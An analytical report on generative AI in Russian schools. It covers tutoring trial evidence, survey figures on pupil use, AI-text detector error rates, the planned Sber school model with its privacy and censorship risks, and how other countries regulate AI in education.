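Critics say much of the research is too weak to support favourable summaries such as the one in Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, whose table reports "substantial learning gains across all studies". De Simone and colleagues list faults that earlier reviews had identified, including reliance on students' own reports of their learning, vague descriptions of what each group did, and no calculation of how many participants a study needed.

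A meta-analysis can't correct such faults by combining more studies. Suppose four weak studies each report an effect of 0.8, because students could still use the chatbot during the test, and two careful ones each report 0.2. The simple average is 0.6, three times what the careful studies found, and adding more weak studies would raise it further.

The best reply is to count only experiments. Contractor and Reyes did this for 14 studies and found an average benefit of 0.19 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. The benefit therefore remains under stricter rules, and it is nearly twice the median for educational experiments in general. But the average does not predict the effect of any one product, because the studies covered both AI tutors with guardrails and ordinary chatbots, and some compared AI with another form of help rather than with normal teaching.

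It also doesn't predict how the weakest pupils will do. Contractor and Reyes ran their own experiment with 211 American undergraduates, who had 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards, but the gain was concentrated in the middle of the score range, and the lowest scores hardly changed. *Verified, not generated* cites a trial in Kenya that gave small-business owners an AI mentor. The mentor had no effect on average, because the strong performers improved and the weak ones got worse.

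### Pupils with diagnosed disabilities

Kravtsov's words do not specify pupils with a diagnosed disability, although the September guidelines let teachers use AI to adapt materials for them.

Pupils who fall behind often have difficulty with something other than the subject itself. A pupil with dyslexia may add fractions well and still fail a word problem because he can't read it fast enough. He needs the problem read aloud, which a program can do, rather than an easier sum. Speech recognition can similarly help a pupil who can explain an answer but not spell it. When the pupil with dyslexia is finally checked on whether he can work without help, he should still be able to use the reading program, because the check is of his maths.

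The evidence is strongest for software that reads text aloud, which existed long before chatbots. Wood and colleagues combined studies of such tools in 2018 and found that pupils with reading disabilities understood a text better by about 0.35 standard deviations when they could listen to it. This result covers only comprehension with the tool and doesn't show that pupils read better without it. In a lesson meant to teach reading, the tool could replace the reading practice they need.

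Chatbots can also simplify any text on request. This could help a pupil with a language disorder follow a history chapter, but the simplified version may leave out something important, such as the cause of a war, and the pupil is the person least able to notice. A teacher should compare the two versions first. Microsoft (2025), in an overview of research on generative AI and learning, reports that it can be an effective resource for students with disabilities, while in other settings it entrenches the low results of the weakest students. The trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone can't establish whether AI helps dyslexic pupils, who might gain more than their classmates from a patient tutor or less from one that communicates in writing.

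Digital Economy makes a bolder claim in its optimistic scenario, that AI assistants in remedial education are already about as effective as human specialists, and it expects large savings there. It cites no trial to support this. A ministry that acted on the claim could end up replacing speech therapists with software that nobody has tested on their pupils.

### Struggling pupils in Russia

In 2018, about 22 per cent of Russian fifteen-year-olds, or about six in a class of 28, scored below the basic level in maths in PISA, the OECD's international test. Pupils below that level have trouble with tasks such as comparing the lengths of two routes or converting a price into another currency. The share was similar in reading and science. There are no Russian results for the 2022 round, so these figures can't show any effect of chatbots.

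Russian pupils take national tests, the All-Russian Check Papers (VPR), from grade 4. These could identify a child's gaps much earlier than the OGE in grade 9. They are less reliable for counting struggling pupils, because schools usually mark the papers themselves and have some reason to be generous.

The help available now depends mostly on the school and the family. Teachers give extra lessons, and parents who can afford it hire tutors. By law, a pupil who fails a subject gets two attempts within a year to make it up. If the pupil fails both, the parents choose between repeating the year, an individual study plan, and an adapted programme if a commission of psychologists, doctors and teachers recommends one. In 2020 the authorities also began the 500+ project, which paired schools that had poor results with outside advisers. Much of this help comes late, after a year of bad marks, whereas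 the boy who wrote 2/5 needs twenty minutes of attention this week. AI would meet a real need if it could provide that attention.

Kravtsov cited no Russian trial when he described this use of AI. Digital Economy gives no measured results for the Skolkovo gymnasium. The school would also be a poor test, because few pupils at a private school resemble the fifth of Russian pupils who are below the basic level.

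The ministry could run a better test fairly cheaply. It could take a hundred ordinary schools, choose half of them at random, give their grade 8 and 9 maths teachers an AI tool, and train them to use it in extra lessons for pupils who had done badly in the VPR. The other schools would get the same number of extra lessons without AI, which would avoid the main weakness of the Nigerian trial. All the pupils would later sit the OGE, and the ministry would publish the results of the weakest third separately.

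## Whether schools can control how pupils use AI

About four in five Russian pupils from grade 6 up say they use AI, and most of those use it every week. Schools can control this fairly well when pupils work in front of a teacher, but poorly when they do homework, which Kravtsov says they copy.

### How many pupils use AI

Verpeta quotes Kravtsov citing children's answers at his open lesson with Gref to support his claim that "practically all" pupils use AI. The lesson took place at School No. 1448 in Moscow and was about communicating with AI safely, according to Sber's press text, which Metro printed as *German Gref and Sergei Kravtsov Hold the First Open Lesson of the School AI Course* (2026). Kravtsov did not say how many children answered. Some may have said yes to please the visitors or kept quiet for fear of looking like cheats.

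Surveys give a better picture of how pupils use AI. *Almost 90% of Senior Pupils Use AI* (RuNews24.ru, 2026) describes a Higher School of Economics (HSE) study as the first large-scale Russian study of AI's influence on schools. *Like Traffic Rules* (Nikonorova, 2026), on Life.ru, gives figures by age, and *Neural Networks Have Become Part of School Life* (2026), on the trade site Sostav.ru, gives more detail. *78% of Russian Teenagers Use AI as an Ordinary Tool* (Izmailov, 2026) reports a survey by the organisers of the student olympiad "I Am a Professional". *Two Thirds of Pupils in Russia Already Use AI* (Lapteva, 2026), in the newspaper Vecherny Bishkek, includes parents' answers.

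| Survey | Who answered | Who uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | Pupils, on the 2025/26 school year | 68% in grades 6–7, 87–90% in the senior grades, 79% overall |
| "I Am a Professional" | 600 pupils aged 14–15, online, February–April 2026 | 78% |
| Parents' survey | Parents, reported in September 2026 | About 62% said their children do |

In the HSE data, nearly a third of pupils in grades 6–7, the closest match to the children at the open lesson, said they did not use AI. "Practically all" is fair for the senior grades but an exaggeration for the younger ones. None of these figures is for primary pupils alone, who make up roughly four in ten Russian schoolchildren and probably use AI much less. But the HSE researchers believe that true use may be higher than they measured, because some pupils hide it to avoid suspicion of copying. Use also spread quickly during the last school year, so the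 spring figures may already be too low.

Reports differ on which grades the 79 per cent covers. Sostav.ru gives grades 6–11, while RT's *Analyst Saprykina: 90% of Senior Pupils Use AI* (2026) gives grades 6–9. Sostav.ru's version fits the other numbers better. If 68 per cent of pupils in grades 6–7 use AI, an average of 79 per cent for grades 6–9 would require about 90 per cent in grades 8–9, the same share as in the senior grades.

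Estimates of how often pupils use AI vary. Maksut Shadaev, the digital development minister, said in June that about 80 per cent of pupils regularly use AI in their studies, according to Vedomosti's *About 80% of Pupils Constantly Use AI Assistants* (2026). In the HSE study, 60 per cent used it at least once a week. A survey by Dnevnik.ru, an online platform for school marks and homework, found daily use in one family in three, according to CNews's *Every Third Family in Russia Uses Neural Networks Daily to Prepare for School* (2026). That figure counts families, so it may include parents who look up the homework themselves.

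How many pupils copy from AI is much less certain. Pupils in the HSE study most often used AI to explain difficult topics in simple language and to find information for lessons. The September guidelines mostly allow these uses from grade 5 with permission, though pupils have an obvious reason to name permitted uses first. Izmailov reports that 71 per cent of the teenagers used AI for study, but this covers essays, problems and explanations, so it includes both pupils who copied every answer and pupils who only asked for an explanation. According to RT, about a quarter of pupils in the HSE study did not check the facts or solutions that AI gave them. That is closer to a measure of copying, although a pupil can copy an answer after checking it.

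Half of parents in a survey by the financial marketplace Finuslugi had at least once noticed a child hiding the use of AI in homework, according to Govorit Moskva's *Two Thirds of Pupils Already Use Neural Networks* (2026). This is reasonable evidence for Kravtsov's "many", since a child who has only asked AI for an explanation has less to hide, but it doesn't show how often children hide it.

The same survey casts doubt on his other observation from the lesson, that children mostly use an American model. Parents named Yandex's Alisa AI most often (45 per cent), followed by Sber's GigaChat (36), ChatGPT (33) and the Chinese DeepSeek (15). But parents may know only about the services their children use openly, and Sostav.ru lists ChatGPT first among the services popular with pupils. Both lists include Russian and foreign services, and Russia can easily regulate only the Russian ones.

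### Permission and age limits

Requiring a teacher's permission to use AI works in the classroom, where the teacher can see pupils' screens. Since December 2023, Russian law has also forbidden pupils to use phones in lessons, even for study, so AI in class has to run on equipment that the school controls. At home, a pupil can ignore a teacher's restriction with little risk.

The rule still has some value at home because it tells honest pupils what the teacher expects and avoids arguments about whether copying an essay was allowed. But if teachers rarely give permission, pupils who use AI sensibly will hide it, as will those who copy. A teacher who often lets pupils ask AI for explanations, and asks them to say when they have done so, may learn more about how they use it at home than one who always refuses.

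Age limits on AI services depend on someone checking the user's age. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, and pupils in grades 5–7 are about 11 to 13. Kravtsov did not name the American model that the children used, but if it was ChatGPT, many of them were probably too young for it. They, or somebody helping them, would also have had to get round OpenAI's restriction on using ChatGPT in Russia, which is a stronger obstacle than a form asking for a date of birth. Checking documents would work better than such a form, but companies would have to collect more data about children, and a child could still use a parent's account.

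HSE researchers who study pupils' use of AI argue against a school ban. Daria Saprykina called a ban pointless in the interview that RT summarised. According to Nikonorova, Alexander Milkus, who heads an HSE laboratory on media in education, wants schools to teach the rules for using AI as persistently as they teach road safety, starting in grades 2–4. Nikonorova also reports his view that critical thinking develops only by 14 or 15. The two views are compatible because children can learn a rule before they can think critically. An eight-year-old can learn to stop at a red light without being able to judge traffic, and could learn "try it yourself first" in the same way. But a rule like that depends on habit, and the new school course on AI starts only in grade 5, later than Milkus proposes.

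### What a detector can prove

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. Its accuracy depends on its detection rate, which is the share of AI-written texts it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags as AI-written.

Suppose a district collects 1,000 essays, of which a chatbot wrote 400. It checks them with a detector that catches 80 per cent of the chatbot's essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. These rates are illustrative and do not describe any particular product.

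| | Detector marks it as AI | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the essay | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| The pupil wrote the essay | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 320 of the 400 copied essays but also flags 30 honest ones, so about one in twelve of the accused pupils is innocent. Accusations from the same detector become less reliable if copying becomes rarer. If only 100 of the 1,000 essays were copied, it would catch 80 and wrongly flag 45, so more than a third of the accused pupils would be innocent.

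The district could adjust the detector so that it marks an essay only when the signs are very strong. If the false-positive rate fell to 1 per cent and the detection rate to 60 per cent, the original 1,000 essays would produce 6 false accusations, but 160 copied essays would go undetected.

The risk that an honest pupil's work will be wrongly flagged as AI-written also grows with each essay. If she writes twenty essays in a year and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false flag, her chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. In reality, a pupil with a plain, regular style might get several false flags while her classmates get none.

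Researchers are also working on detecting partly generated texts, which is harder than detecting wholly generated ones. HSE University's *AI vs AI* describes two systems for finding AI-generated insertions in scientific texts. One of them, Papilusion, looks for passages that a neural network has changed by swapping synonyms or summarising. A similar tool might eventually help teachers with essays that pupils wrote partly with a chatbot. But Papilusion's developers intend it for scientific publications, and a grade 7 essay is shorter and clumsier. A detector also cannot show whether the teacher had allowed the pupil to use AI.

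AI detectors cannot help with much of mathematics. A correct solution of 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 has the same few lines whether a pupil or a chatbot produced it, and a handwritten copy does not show where the solution came from.

The ministry is therefore right not to treat detectors as conclusive. A teacher can reasonably use one to choose which pupils to question, as long as the mark depends on their answers, but the questioning takes time. Suppose a literature teacher has four classes of 28 and receives 112 essays, with the same share of copying and the same detector as in the table. The detector would flag about 39 of them, and spending five minutes with each of those pupils would take three and a quarter hours for one assignment.

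### Work in class, interviews and exams

If pupils write essays by hand in class with their phones away, the teacher has little need to prove who wrote them. But this takes up lesson time. A grade 7 class has about two literature lessons a week, or 68 a year, and an essay can easily take two of them. Moving six essays from home into the classroom would use 12 lessons, nearly a fifth of the year's total. Pupils would also lose the chance to put a draft aside and rewrite it the next day, which is one of the better reasons for setting essays as homework.

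Questioning pupils about their homework takes less time if the teacher picks a few at random. A teacher who questions four of 28 pupils for two minutes each spends eight minutes per lesson. Each pupil has a one in seven chance of being picked in any lesson, and a 79 per cent chance of being picked at least once in ten lessons. A pupil who copies every evening will probably have to explain a copied answer within a few weeks.

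The method isn't foolproof, because a pupil can memorise the chatbot's explanation, though he may learn some of what the homework was supposed to teach. A bigger problem is that a shy child, or one with a speech disorder, may understand the work but explain it badly. Such a pupil should be able to show his understanding another way, perhaps by solving a similar problem on paper.

Schools have the firmest control over AI use in state exams, but pupils don't sit the first of these until the end of grade 9. The guidelines also exclude AI from interim assessment, which schools conduct themselves, so a school can find a gap in a pupil's knowledge earlier if it supervises those tests properly.

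Exams are better at measuring the result of copying than at preventing it. In the Turkish trial, even an unaided exam at the end of every session did not prevent the harm, and the pupils did not notice it. A fifteen-year-old who copies in October may sincerely believe that he is preparing for the OGE. Short unaided tests every week or two would correct that belief sooner.

### Homework modes

Schools can't control what an AI service gives pupils at home, but the service can. A Russian service could offer a homework mode that asks pupils for their first attempt and responds with a hint, much like the guardrails in the Turkish trial.

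Companies also have a reason to do the opposite, since a tired pupil may prefer a service that finishes the exercise, as the homework agent Losev complained about offered to do. Gref said at the open lesson that Sber and the ministry are creating a neural network for schools that will take account of pupils' ages. Even if it gives excellent hints, pupils will be able to switch to another chatbot. The shares for the four services in the Finuslugi survey add up to 129 per cent, so some children already use more than one.

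A homework mode would therefore mainly help pupils who want to learn but give in to an easy answer when one is available, and there may be many such pupils. It would do little to stop pupils who have decided to copy, unless every popular service had the same restrictions.

### Teachers' time and training

The September guidelines leave most decisions to teachers, many of whom have little experience with AI. In August, RIA Novosti's *About 40% of Teachers in Russia Use AI in Their Work* (2026), citing Gazeta.ru, reported that 33 per cent adapt generated templates to their own classes. If these figures are right, most teachers do not use AI at work but have to decide when pupils may use it. A history teacher who has never asked a chatbot about the Decembrists will struggle to guess which of her questions it can answer in full.

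Milkus has called for a course in "modern literacy" and for training teachers to work with the new technologies, Sostav.ru reports. Pupils need similar training. About 80 per cent had come across errors in AI's answers, but most could not recognise AI-written text. Teachers may be better at spotting it in their own pupils' work because they know how each child usually writes, but this helps least in September, when the class is new.

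The ministry has begun to respond, and its plan for the new course is now clearer, despite the conflicting start dates. According to Metro, more than a thousand schools are trying out the course until 23 December, and all schools are to introduce it from 1 September 2027. Russia has roughly 40,000 schools, so the trial reaches about one in forty. Kravtsov said that a textbook and a special platform are in preparation. The organisers expect the course to help teachers use AI in other subjects.

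In November the ministry and Sber also brought together more than 100 participants from 20 regions, who tried an AI assistant for teachers and practised using AI agents in school work. *Sber and the Education Ministry Hold a Working Session on Using AI in Education* (2026), from the local news site V Gorode N, describes the event, which was partly a way to collect proposals for the state school model. About five people per region can't train a region's teachers unless somebody pays for them to pass on what they learned.

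The published summaries of the guidelines describe duties and permitted uses but mention no extra paid time for teachers to check who did the homework through interviews and in-class essays. The ministry could make time for this by paying for an hour a week of individual questioning or by cutting the number of assignments teachers must mark. Otherwise, teachers with small classes and energy to spare will most likely enforce the rules strictly, while others enforce them in name only.

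### What remains for parents and companies

A school can decide which work counts towards a mark and under what conditions pupils do it. If homework counts for little and a short unaided test counts for a lot, copying no longer earns good marks, and the school doesn't have to catch anyone. But pupils who copy an exercise still miss the practice. Only somebody at home can make sure that a pupil tries it first, and many parents do not see that as their job. In the Finuslugi survey, 22 per cent of parents encouraged the use of AI for study and only 20 per cent disapproved of it. Of the parents who had noticed a child hiding AI use, nearly 30 per cent tried to explain why pupils should not leave their work to AI, 7 per cent scolded the child and 17 per cent saw no problem.

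Schools could help parents by telling them which assignments pupils must do on their own. A teacher could write, for example, that the ten equations are practice for Friday's test, and that a chatbot may explain mistakes but pupils must make the first attempt themselves. Parents would find this easier to act on than a general warning about neural networks. It would not help children whose parents work in the evenings. Their only control at home is what the company has built into the chatbot, and the state can require a hints-only mode from Yandex and Sber far more easily than from OpenAI or DeepSeek.

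## Whether a state-built model would be safer for pupils

A school chatbot that ran in Russia would keep pupils' conversations away from foreign companies, and it could match its answers to the curriculum. The Russian state could also more easily find out what children ask and decide what answers they get. Pupils could still copy homework from it as easily as from an American chatbot.

### From a teacher's request to an agreement with Sber

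Alexei Morozov, an informatics teacher from the Tver region and Teacher of the Year 2026, proposed the idea at Putin's video meeting with prize-winning teachers on 5 October. He asked for a neural network trained on the common curricula and textbooks and on content that promotes traditional values. Putin called the idea "absolutely right" and said it was a pity he hadn't thought of it himself (Latukhina, 2026, *Putin Approves the Idea of Creating a Neural Network in Education*, Rossiyskaya Gazeta).

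At the same meeting, Kravtsov promised to carry out the proposal while taking account of the risks Putin had mentioned (Vasilyeva, *Education Ministry Will Create a Neural Network in Education*, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, 2026). Four days later he said the ministry had made its decision and was choosing a technology partner (RIA Novosti, *Education Ministry Will Create a Sovereign AI in the Education System*, 2026). Unless officials had already been working on the idea, four days was hardly enough time to compare a new model with cheaper options, such as adding a homework mode to chatbots that pupils already use.

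Kravtsov and Gref signed an agreement on 15 November to create the model, according to Life.ru's *Education Ministry and Sber Will Create a Special Neural Network for Russian Schools* (2026).

Kravtsov has already delayed the model's presentation. On 11 November he expected to present it before the end of this school year, "and maybe even earlier", Belkin reported. By 6 December he was promising it for September 2027, according to RIA Novosti's *Education Ministry Will Present the First AI Model for Schools in September* (2026). Even then, pupils may not get it at once. The education ministry plans to test the model after presenting it, Lebedev (2026) reports in *Education Ministry Reveals What the Neural Network for Russian Schools Will Be Like*, for the Defence Ministry's television channel Zvezda.

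### What Sber is supposed to build

Sber will base the school model on GigaChat, its existing general-purpose model. The digital development ministry is also involved, and Kommersant's *Neural Network Called to the Blackboard* (2026) mentions other leading Russian companies without naming them.

According to Belkin, a Russian law on AI that took effect in July defines a "sovereign" model as one that has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and that Russian legal entities fully control. The model must also comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". A billion parameters is a low threshold, since OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Meeting the definition is therefore little evidence that a model can explain a school subject well.

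The ministry has described three main tasks for the model. According to Lebedev, it should help pupils, including those who struggle with a subject or topic, learn and revise the curriculum, reduce teachers' administrative work, and teach children to check AI's answers. Kommersant also mentions pupils who have to study at home, for whom a tool that can explain a topic repeatedly could be especially useful.

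Unlike the ministry, Putin wanted a network "first of all" for the teacher and only to some extent for the pupil, when needed and in the right amounts (Rutkovskaya, 2026, *Putin Supports the Idea of Creating a Neural Network in Education*). The trials with struggling pupils support his priority better than the ministry's, because the clearest gain came when a human tutor used the AI.

Neither the ministry's description nor the reports of the agreement include a price. Running the model could cost more than adapting it. If ten million pupils each asked it ten questions on 170 school days, it would produce 17 billion answers a year. At a hypothetical price of five kopecks per answer, that would cost 850 million roubles. For the model to stay free for schools, someone has to keep paying this bill, and a bank that pays it will have more influence over the service than one that only sold the software.

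According to V Gorode N, Gref said Sber and its partners were the first in the world to create a specialised AI model for schools. Kravtsov told journalists that the product has no counterpart abroad. Whether these claims are true depends on what counts as a model. The education department of New South Wales, Australia, already has a school chatbot, NSWEduChat, which asks guiding questions and keeps to educational topics. It uses existing language models, but Sber is also starting from an existing one. The ministry could learn from the Australian experience before writing its own requirements.

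### What a chatbot receives

Kravtsov's case against foreign models is that children's personal data "leak out" and that someone may use the data to cause harm once the children are adults. Verpeta quotes him as saying the pupils at the open lesson did not understand this.

When a grade 6 pupil photographs a page of his exercise book and asks a chatbot what he did wrong, his phone sends the picture to the chatbot company's servers, along with his question and earlier messages in the conversation. The picture may show his name, class and school. The company also receives his IP address, which gives his approximate location, and details of his device. If he has an account, the company can link all this to an email address or phone number and to everything he asked before.

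The model needs only the question and the exercise. But the company may store everything else it receives, let staff read some conversations to check for abuse, and use conversations to train later models. OpenAI trains on conversations from ordinary ChatGPT accounts by default, although users can switch this off. The data leaves Russia without any hacking, because the service must receive the question to answer it.

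The later harm that Kravtsov describes is possible. A thirteen-year-old might tell a chatbot about drinking, self-harm or a parent's debts, and someone who stole the conversation could blackmail her at twenty-five. In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Kravtsov gave no example of a Russian pupil harmed in this way. Questions about schoolwork are of little use to a blackmailer, so the danger comes mainly from the personal conversations that children have with a chatbot once they are used to it.

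His argument also depends on pupils mostly using an American model, but parents in the Finuslugi survey reported that many already use Russian ones. For a child who already uses GigaChat, a school version would not change the country where her data are stored.

### What changes when the servers are in Russia

Hosting the model in Russia would put pupils' data under Russian law, and the authorities could punish the company responsible for it. Since 2025 they have been able to fine companies a share of their turnover for repeated leaks. A parent in Tver would have a better chance of getting Sber to delete a child's conversations than of getting OpenAI to, especially since OpenAI does not officially serve Russia.

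But moving the servers does not reduce the data a chatbot receives, and Russian companies have leaks too. Sberbank confirmed in 2019 that an employee had stolen and sold data on its customers' credit cards. In 2022, data on users of Yandex's food delivery service appeared online, including their phone numbers and addresses.

Government approval is not much reassurance either. Human Rights Watch (2022), in *How Dare They Peep into My Private Life?*, examined more than 160 online learning products that governments had endorsed during the pandemic and found that 89 per cent handled data in ways that endangered or violated children's rights. Many sent the data to advertising companies. These products were not chatbots, but the finding is a good reason for outsiders to inspect the school model's data flows before children use it.

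The school model could also have access to more data about a pupil than ChatGPT does. Gref wants to connect AI to existing information systems, under "the strictest" cybersecurity requirements, and to make the learning process more transparent. If those systems include electronic registers, the model could draw on the marks that teachers should keep out of AI services under the September guidelines. A child who uses a foreign chatbot under an invented name reveals less than one who logs in with a school account linked to his full record.

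Sber is also the country's largest bank. Many of these pupils will later ask it for a mortgage, and some will apply to it for a job. Nobody has shown that Sber plans to use school data in either decision, but Kravtsov fears this kind of later harm from foreign companies. A clause in the agreement forbidding the bank to combine school records with customer records would address the risk more directly than calling the model "sovereign".

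### The state as a reader

Cybersecurity protects conversations from thieves, but not from officials who have a legal right to see them. Russian law requires services on the state's register of "organisers of information dissemination" to store users' messages and give the security services access to them. Companies outside the register must also answer lawful requests from investigators.

Some questions could be riskier to ask a school chatbot than a foreign one. A grade 10 pupil whose brother is in the army might ask how a soldier can refuse to fight. If she used a foreign service, Russian investigators would find it hard to get the conversation without taking her phone. A school service could store her question under her name, and investigators could get it with a simple legal procedure. Since September 2025 Russia has also fined people for deliberately searching for material on its list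 of extremist publications, and these fines can apply from the age of 16. A court might not treat a question to a chatbot as a search, but a 16-year-old can't be expected to know that.

Even if no official ever reads their questions, pupils may stop asking about anything sensitive. The loss would be greatest for children who have no adult to ask.

American companies also give data to their own authorities when the law requires it, but American police have little reason to care what a schoolgirl in Tver thinks about the army. The Russian state has power over her school, her family and her future. Keeping data in Russia helps protect pupils from foreign companies, but to protect them from their own state it helps to collect less data and delete it soon.

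The developers still have time to decide what data to keep about pupils. In November V Gorode N reported that the concept and technical specification were still in progress, with teachers from the regions contributing. Sber could store the pupil's level in each topic and delete the conversations after, say, a month. It could also replace the child's name with a random number that only the school could match to the child. Pupils would still get most of the help with fractions, and a thief or an investigator would find much less about them.

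### Approved answers in maths and history

Kravtsov promises that the model will contain verified and reliable information. Kommersant's version is stricter and says the model will be based only on verified methods and reliable information. That can't be literally true of its training data. If a pupil uses 120 textbooks in eleven years and each has 100,000 words, they contain 12 million words. Large language models are trained on trillions of words. The textbooks would make up about a millionth of a ten-trillion-word training set, so GigaChat must have learned most of its language and facts from other sources.

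The developers can train GigaChat further on approved textbooks and model answers, or have the program look up a relevant approved passage and give it to the model with each pupil's question. They can also filter questions and answers, blocking some topics or replacing the model's reply with a prepared one. Looking up passages makes invented facts less likely, but the model can still misread a passage, so Kravtsov is right to want tests before he decides whether to introduce it.

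In maths, a grade 7 pupil would benefit from getting the method her teacher uses, in the same notation, rather than a grade 10 shortcut she can't follow. For a date in the Decembrist revolt, the textbook is also a better source than a chatbot's unaided answer.

The same technique would also repeat a textbook's bias. Since 2023 the history textbook for grades 10 and 11, by the presidential aide Vladimir Medinsky and the university rector Anatoly Torkunov, has presented the invasion of Ukraine much as the government does. A model that looks up the approved passage would give a pupil the government's explanation of the war as verified fact. The developers would have little choice, because Russia has punished "false information" about its army since 2022 and a sovereign model must by definition comply with the law. Morozov had asked for content that promotes traditional values from the start.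 Kravtsov said in November that the network should also help develop the system of moral upbringing in schools, so its answers are meant to shape pupils' outlook as well as their knowledge.

Tests of existing models suggest how a state-built one might handle politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia with questions about political figures in six languages. It counted both refusals and answers that left out or played down important facts, and found censorship in models from all these places, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience. An audit of chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine, published by the research project Policy Genome in January 2026, found that Yandex's assistant Alisa mostly refused to answer in English and mostly repeated the official Russian account when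 asked in Russian.

These tests covered general chatbots, and the school model does not exist yet. But developers would have more reason to make a school model cautious than to make GigaChat or Alisa cautious, since it would be for children and the ministry would be responsible for it.

Supporters can fairly reply that foreign models are not neutral either, and that Russian pupils already learn history from the official textbook. But the textbook is the same for everyone, and parents, journalists and historians can read and criticise it. A chatbot gives each pupil a different answer in private, and it also answers follow-up questions that the textbook doesn't cover. The ministry could open the model to the same criticism by publishing the approved sources and blocked topics, and by letting outside historians question the model before its release.

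After trying the platform in November, Morozov praised how it handled teaching materials but said its answers needed an additional ethical check, Life.ru reports. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko told the same meeting that the most important thing was to do no harm, and that testing would have to confirm academic reliability. In these remarks, neither man said who would decide which answers about the war are ethical or reliable.

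The promise of verified content also works against the ministry's aim that pupils learn to judge and check AI's answers. A pupil who has heard that the school model contains only reliable information has less reason to check its answers.

### Equal access to a weaker model

A free model for all schools would help families who can't pay for a good tutor or a subscription. Putin has asked for equal opportunities at the start and throughout pupils' later development, according to RIA Novosti's *Putin Calls for Equal Opportunities in Using AI* (2026). But he was talking about children who train their own abilities instead of pressing buttons, so giving them all the same program would meet only part of his demand. In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more than weaker ones from the same chatbot in the same lessons.

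Teachers will also differ in their training. Kravtsov said in November that more than 250,000 had joined a programme on using AI in their work. This is a large number for a new programme, but Russia has over a million schoolteachers. Pupils in a village school with a slow connection and a teacher who has not had the training may get less benefit from the same model than pupils elsewhere.

A state-built model may also be weaker than its foreign rivals. American and Chinese developers have far more computing power, and sanctions make it harder for Russian companies to buy advanced chips. This probably matters little for fractions, since a modest model can give a decent hint when it has the correct solution. A grade 11 pupil working on a physics project, or a teacher who wants a subtle mistake explained, will notice the difference sooner. The ministry could measure the difference by giving the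 school model and several rivals the same few hundred exercises and having teachers mark the explanations without knowing which model wrote them.

Quality also affects how well the safety features protect pupils. Kravtsov plans to recommend the model as a supplement to traditional schooling, which leaves pupils free to use others. If it is dull, slow or evasive, they will take their questions to other chatbots and share the personal data it was meant to protect. The state could respond by blocking foreign chatbots, much as it slowed down YouTube in 2024. That would increase use of the school model without improving it, and would remove the easiest way for pupils to compare its account of the war with another.

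### Copying is a separate problem

Hosting and filtering have no effect on the danger that Kravtsov stressed on 26 November. A pupil who gets a finished solution to 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 misses the same practice whether it comes from a server in Moscow or in California. If the solution matches her textbook, her teacher will find it even harder to recognise as copied.

| Feature | What it can reduce | What it leaves or adds |
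|---|---|---|
| Servers in Russia | Foreign companies' access to pupils' data | Leaks at home, and easier access for the Russian state |
| Approved materials and filters | Invented facts and unsuitable content | One-sided answers about politics and recent history |
| School accounts linked to records | Wrong age settings and badly chosen exercises | A named record of what each child asked |
| Tutoring guardrails | Finished answers to homework | Pupils who switch to another chatbot |

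Lebedev reports that the ministry plans for the network to guide pupils step by step to their own solutions, rather than give them ready answers or do their homework. This is the promise most relevant to Kravtsov's warning, but it does not require a Russian model, since Gemini's Guided Learning mode already works this way.

A state project does have one advantage here. Guardrails like those in the Turkish trial depend on notes that teachers prepare for each exercise, and a maths textbook may contain a thousand exercises, too many for one school to prepare. Because Russian schools increasingly share the same textbooks, the ministry could pay a team of good teachers to write the notes once for all of them. Any chatbot, including Yandex's, could then use the notes, so pupils would benefit even if they never opened the state's own model.

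## Whether countries that regulate AI in schools get better results

The latest international test results give little support to Kravtsov's claim that education is getting worse in countries that do not regulate AI. Between 2022 and 2025, scores in the United States, which leaves most AI rules to states and school districts, changed about as much as scores in Estonia and South Korea. The results can't disprove his claim either, because most of the rules came too late to affect the scores.

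Verpeta quotes Kravtsov as saying on 20 November that "we see" a fall in quality in the countries that do not regulate the use of AI. He named no country, test or year.

It is also unclear what Kravtsov counts as regulation. Right after making the claim, he said it was very important to regulate AI and to explain its advantages and risks to pupils, and then described the new school course. So he probably meant rules for schools and lessons about AI, rather than a general law on technology companies. If so, the United States is the most obvious large country he could have had in mind, but this is a guess.

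### Rules in four countries

China has the clearest restrictions on young children's use of AI. In May 2025 its education ministry issued guidelines under which primary pupils may not independently use chatbots that generate open-ended content, though teachers may use them in class. Older pupils get more freedom in stages, but no pupil may hand in AI-generated text as homework. The ministry also wants every school to teach AI by 2030. Beijing has required at least eight hours of AI lessons a year since September 2025.

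Estonia took the opposite approach with older pupils, trying to shape how they use AI by giving them a better tool. Its national programme, TI-Hüpe ("AI Leap"), began in the 2025/26 school year with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11. The state and private donors pay for educational versions of commercial chatbots and train the teachers. The programme is due to expand to vocational schools in 2026.

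South Korea introduced AI textbooks in March 2025 for maths, English and informatics in selected grades. These tablet programs adapted exercises to each pupil and were more like the older tutoring software in India than ChatGPT. The government had wanted to make them compulsory, but teachers and parents objected to the rush and the extra screen time. In August 2025 parliament downgraded them from textbooks to supplementary material, which schools don't have to use. The decision concerned a product the state had chosen for schools and did not affect pupils' use of chatbots at home.

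In the United States, no federal rule determines when a pupil may use a chatbot. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices in January 2023 and reversed the decision four months later. Tennessee and Ohio require school districts by law to adopt an AI policy, but the districts decide much of its content. Meanwhile, use has grown quickly. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 54 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot for schoolwork. A 2024 Pew survey found 26 per cent, but it covered only ChatGPT.

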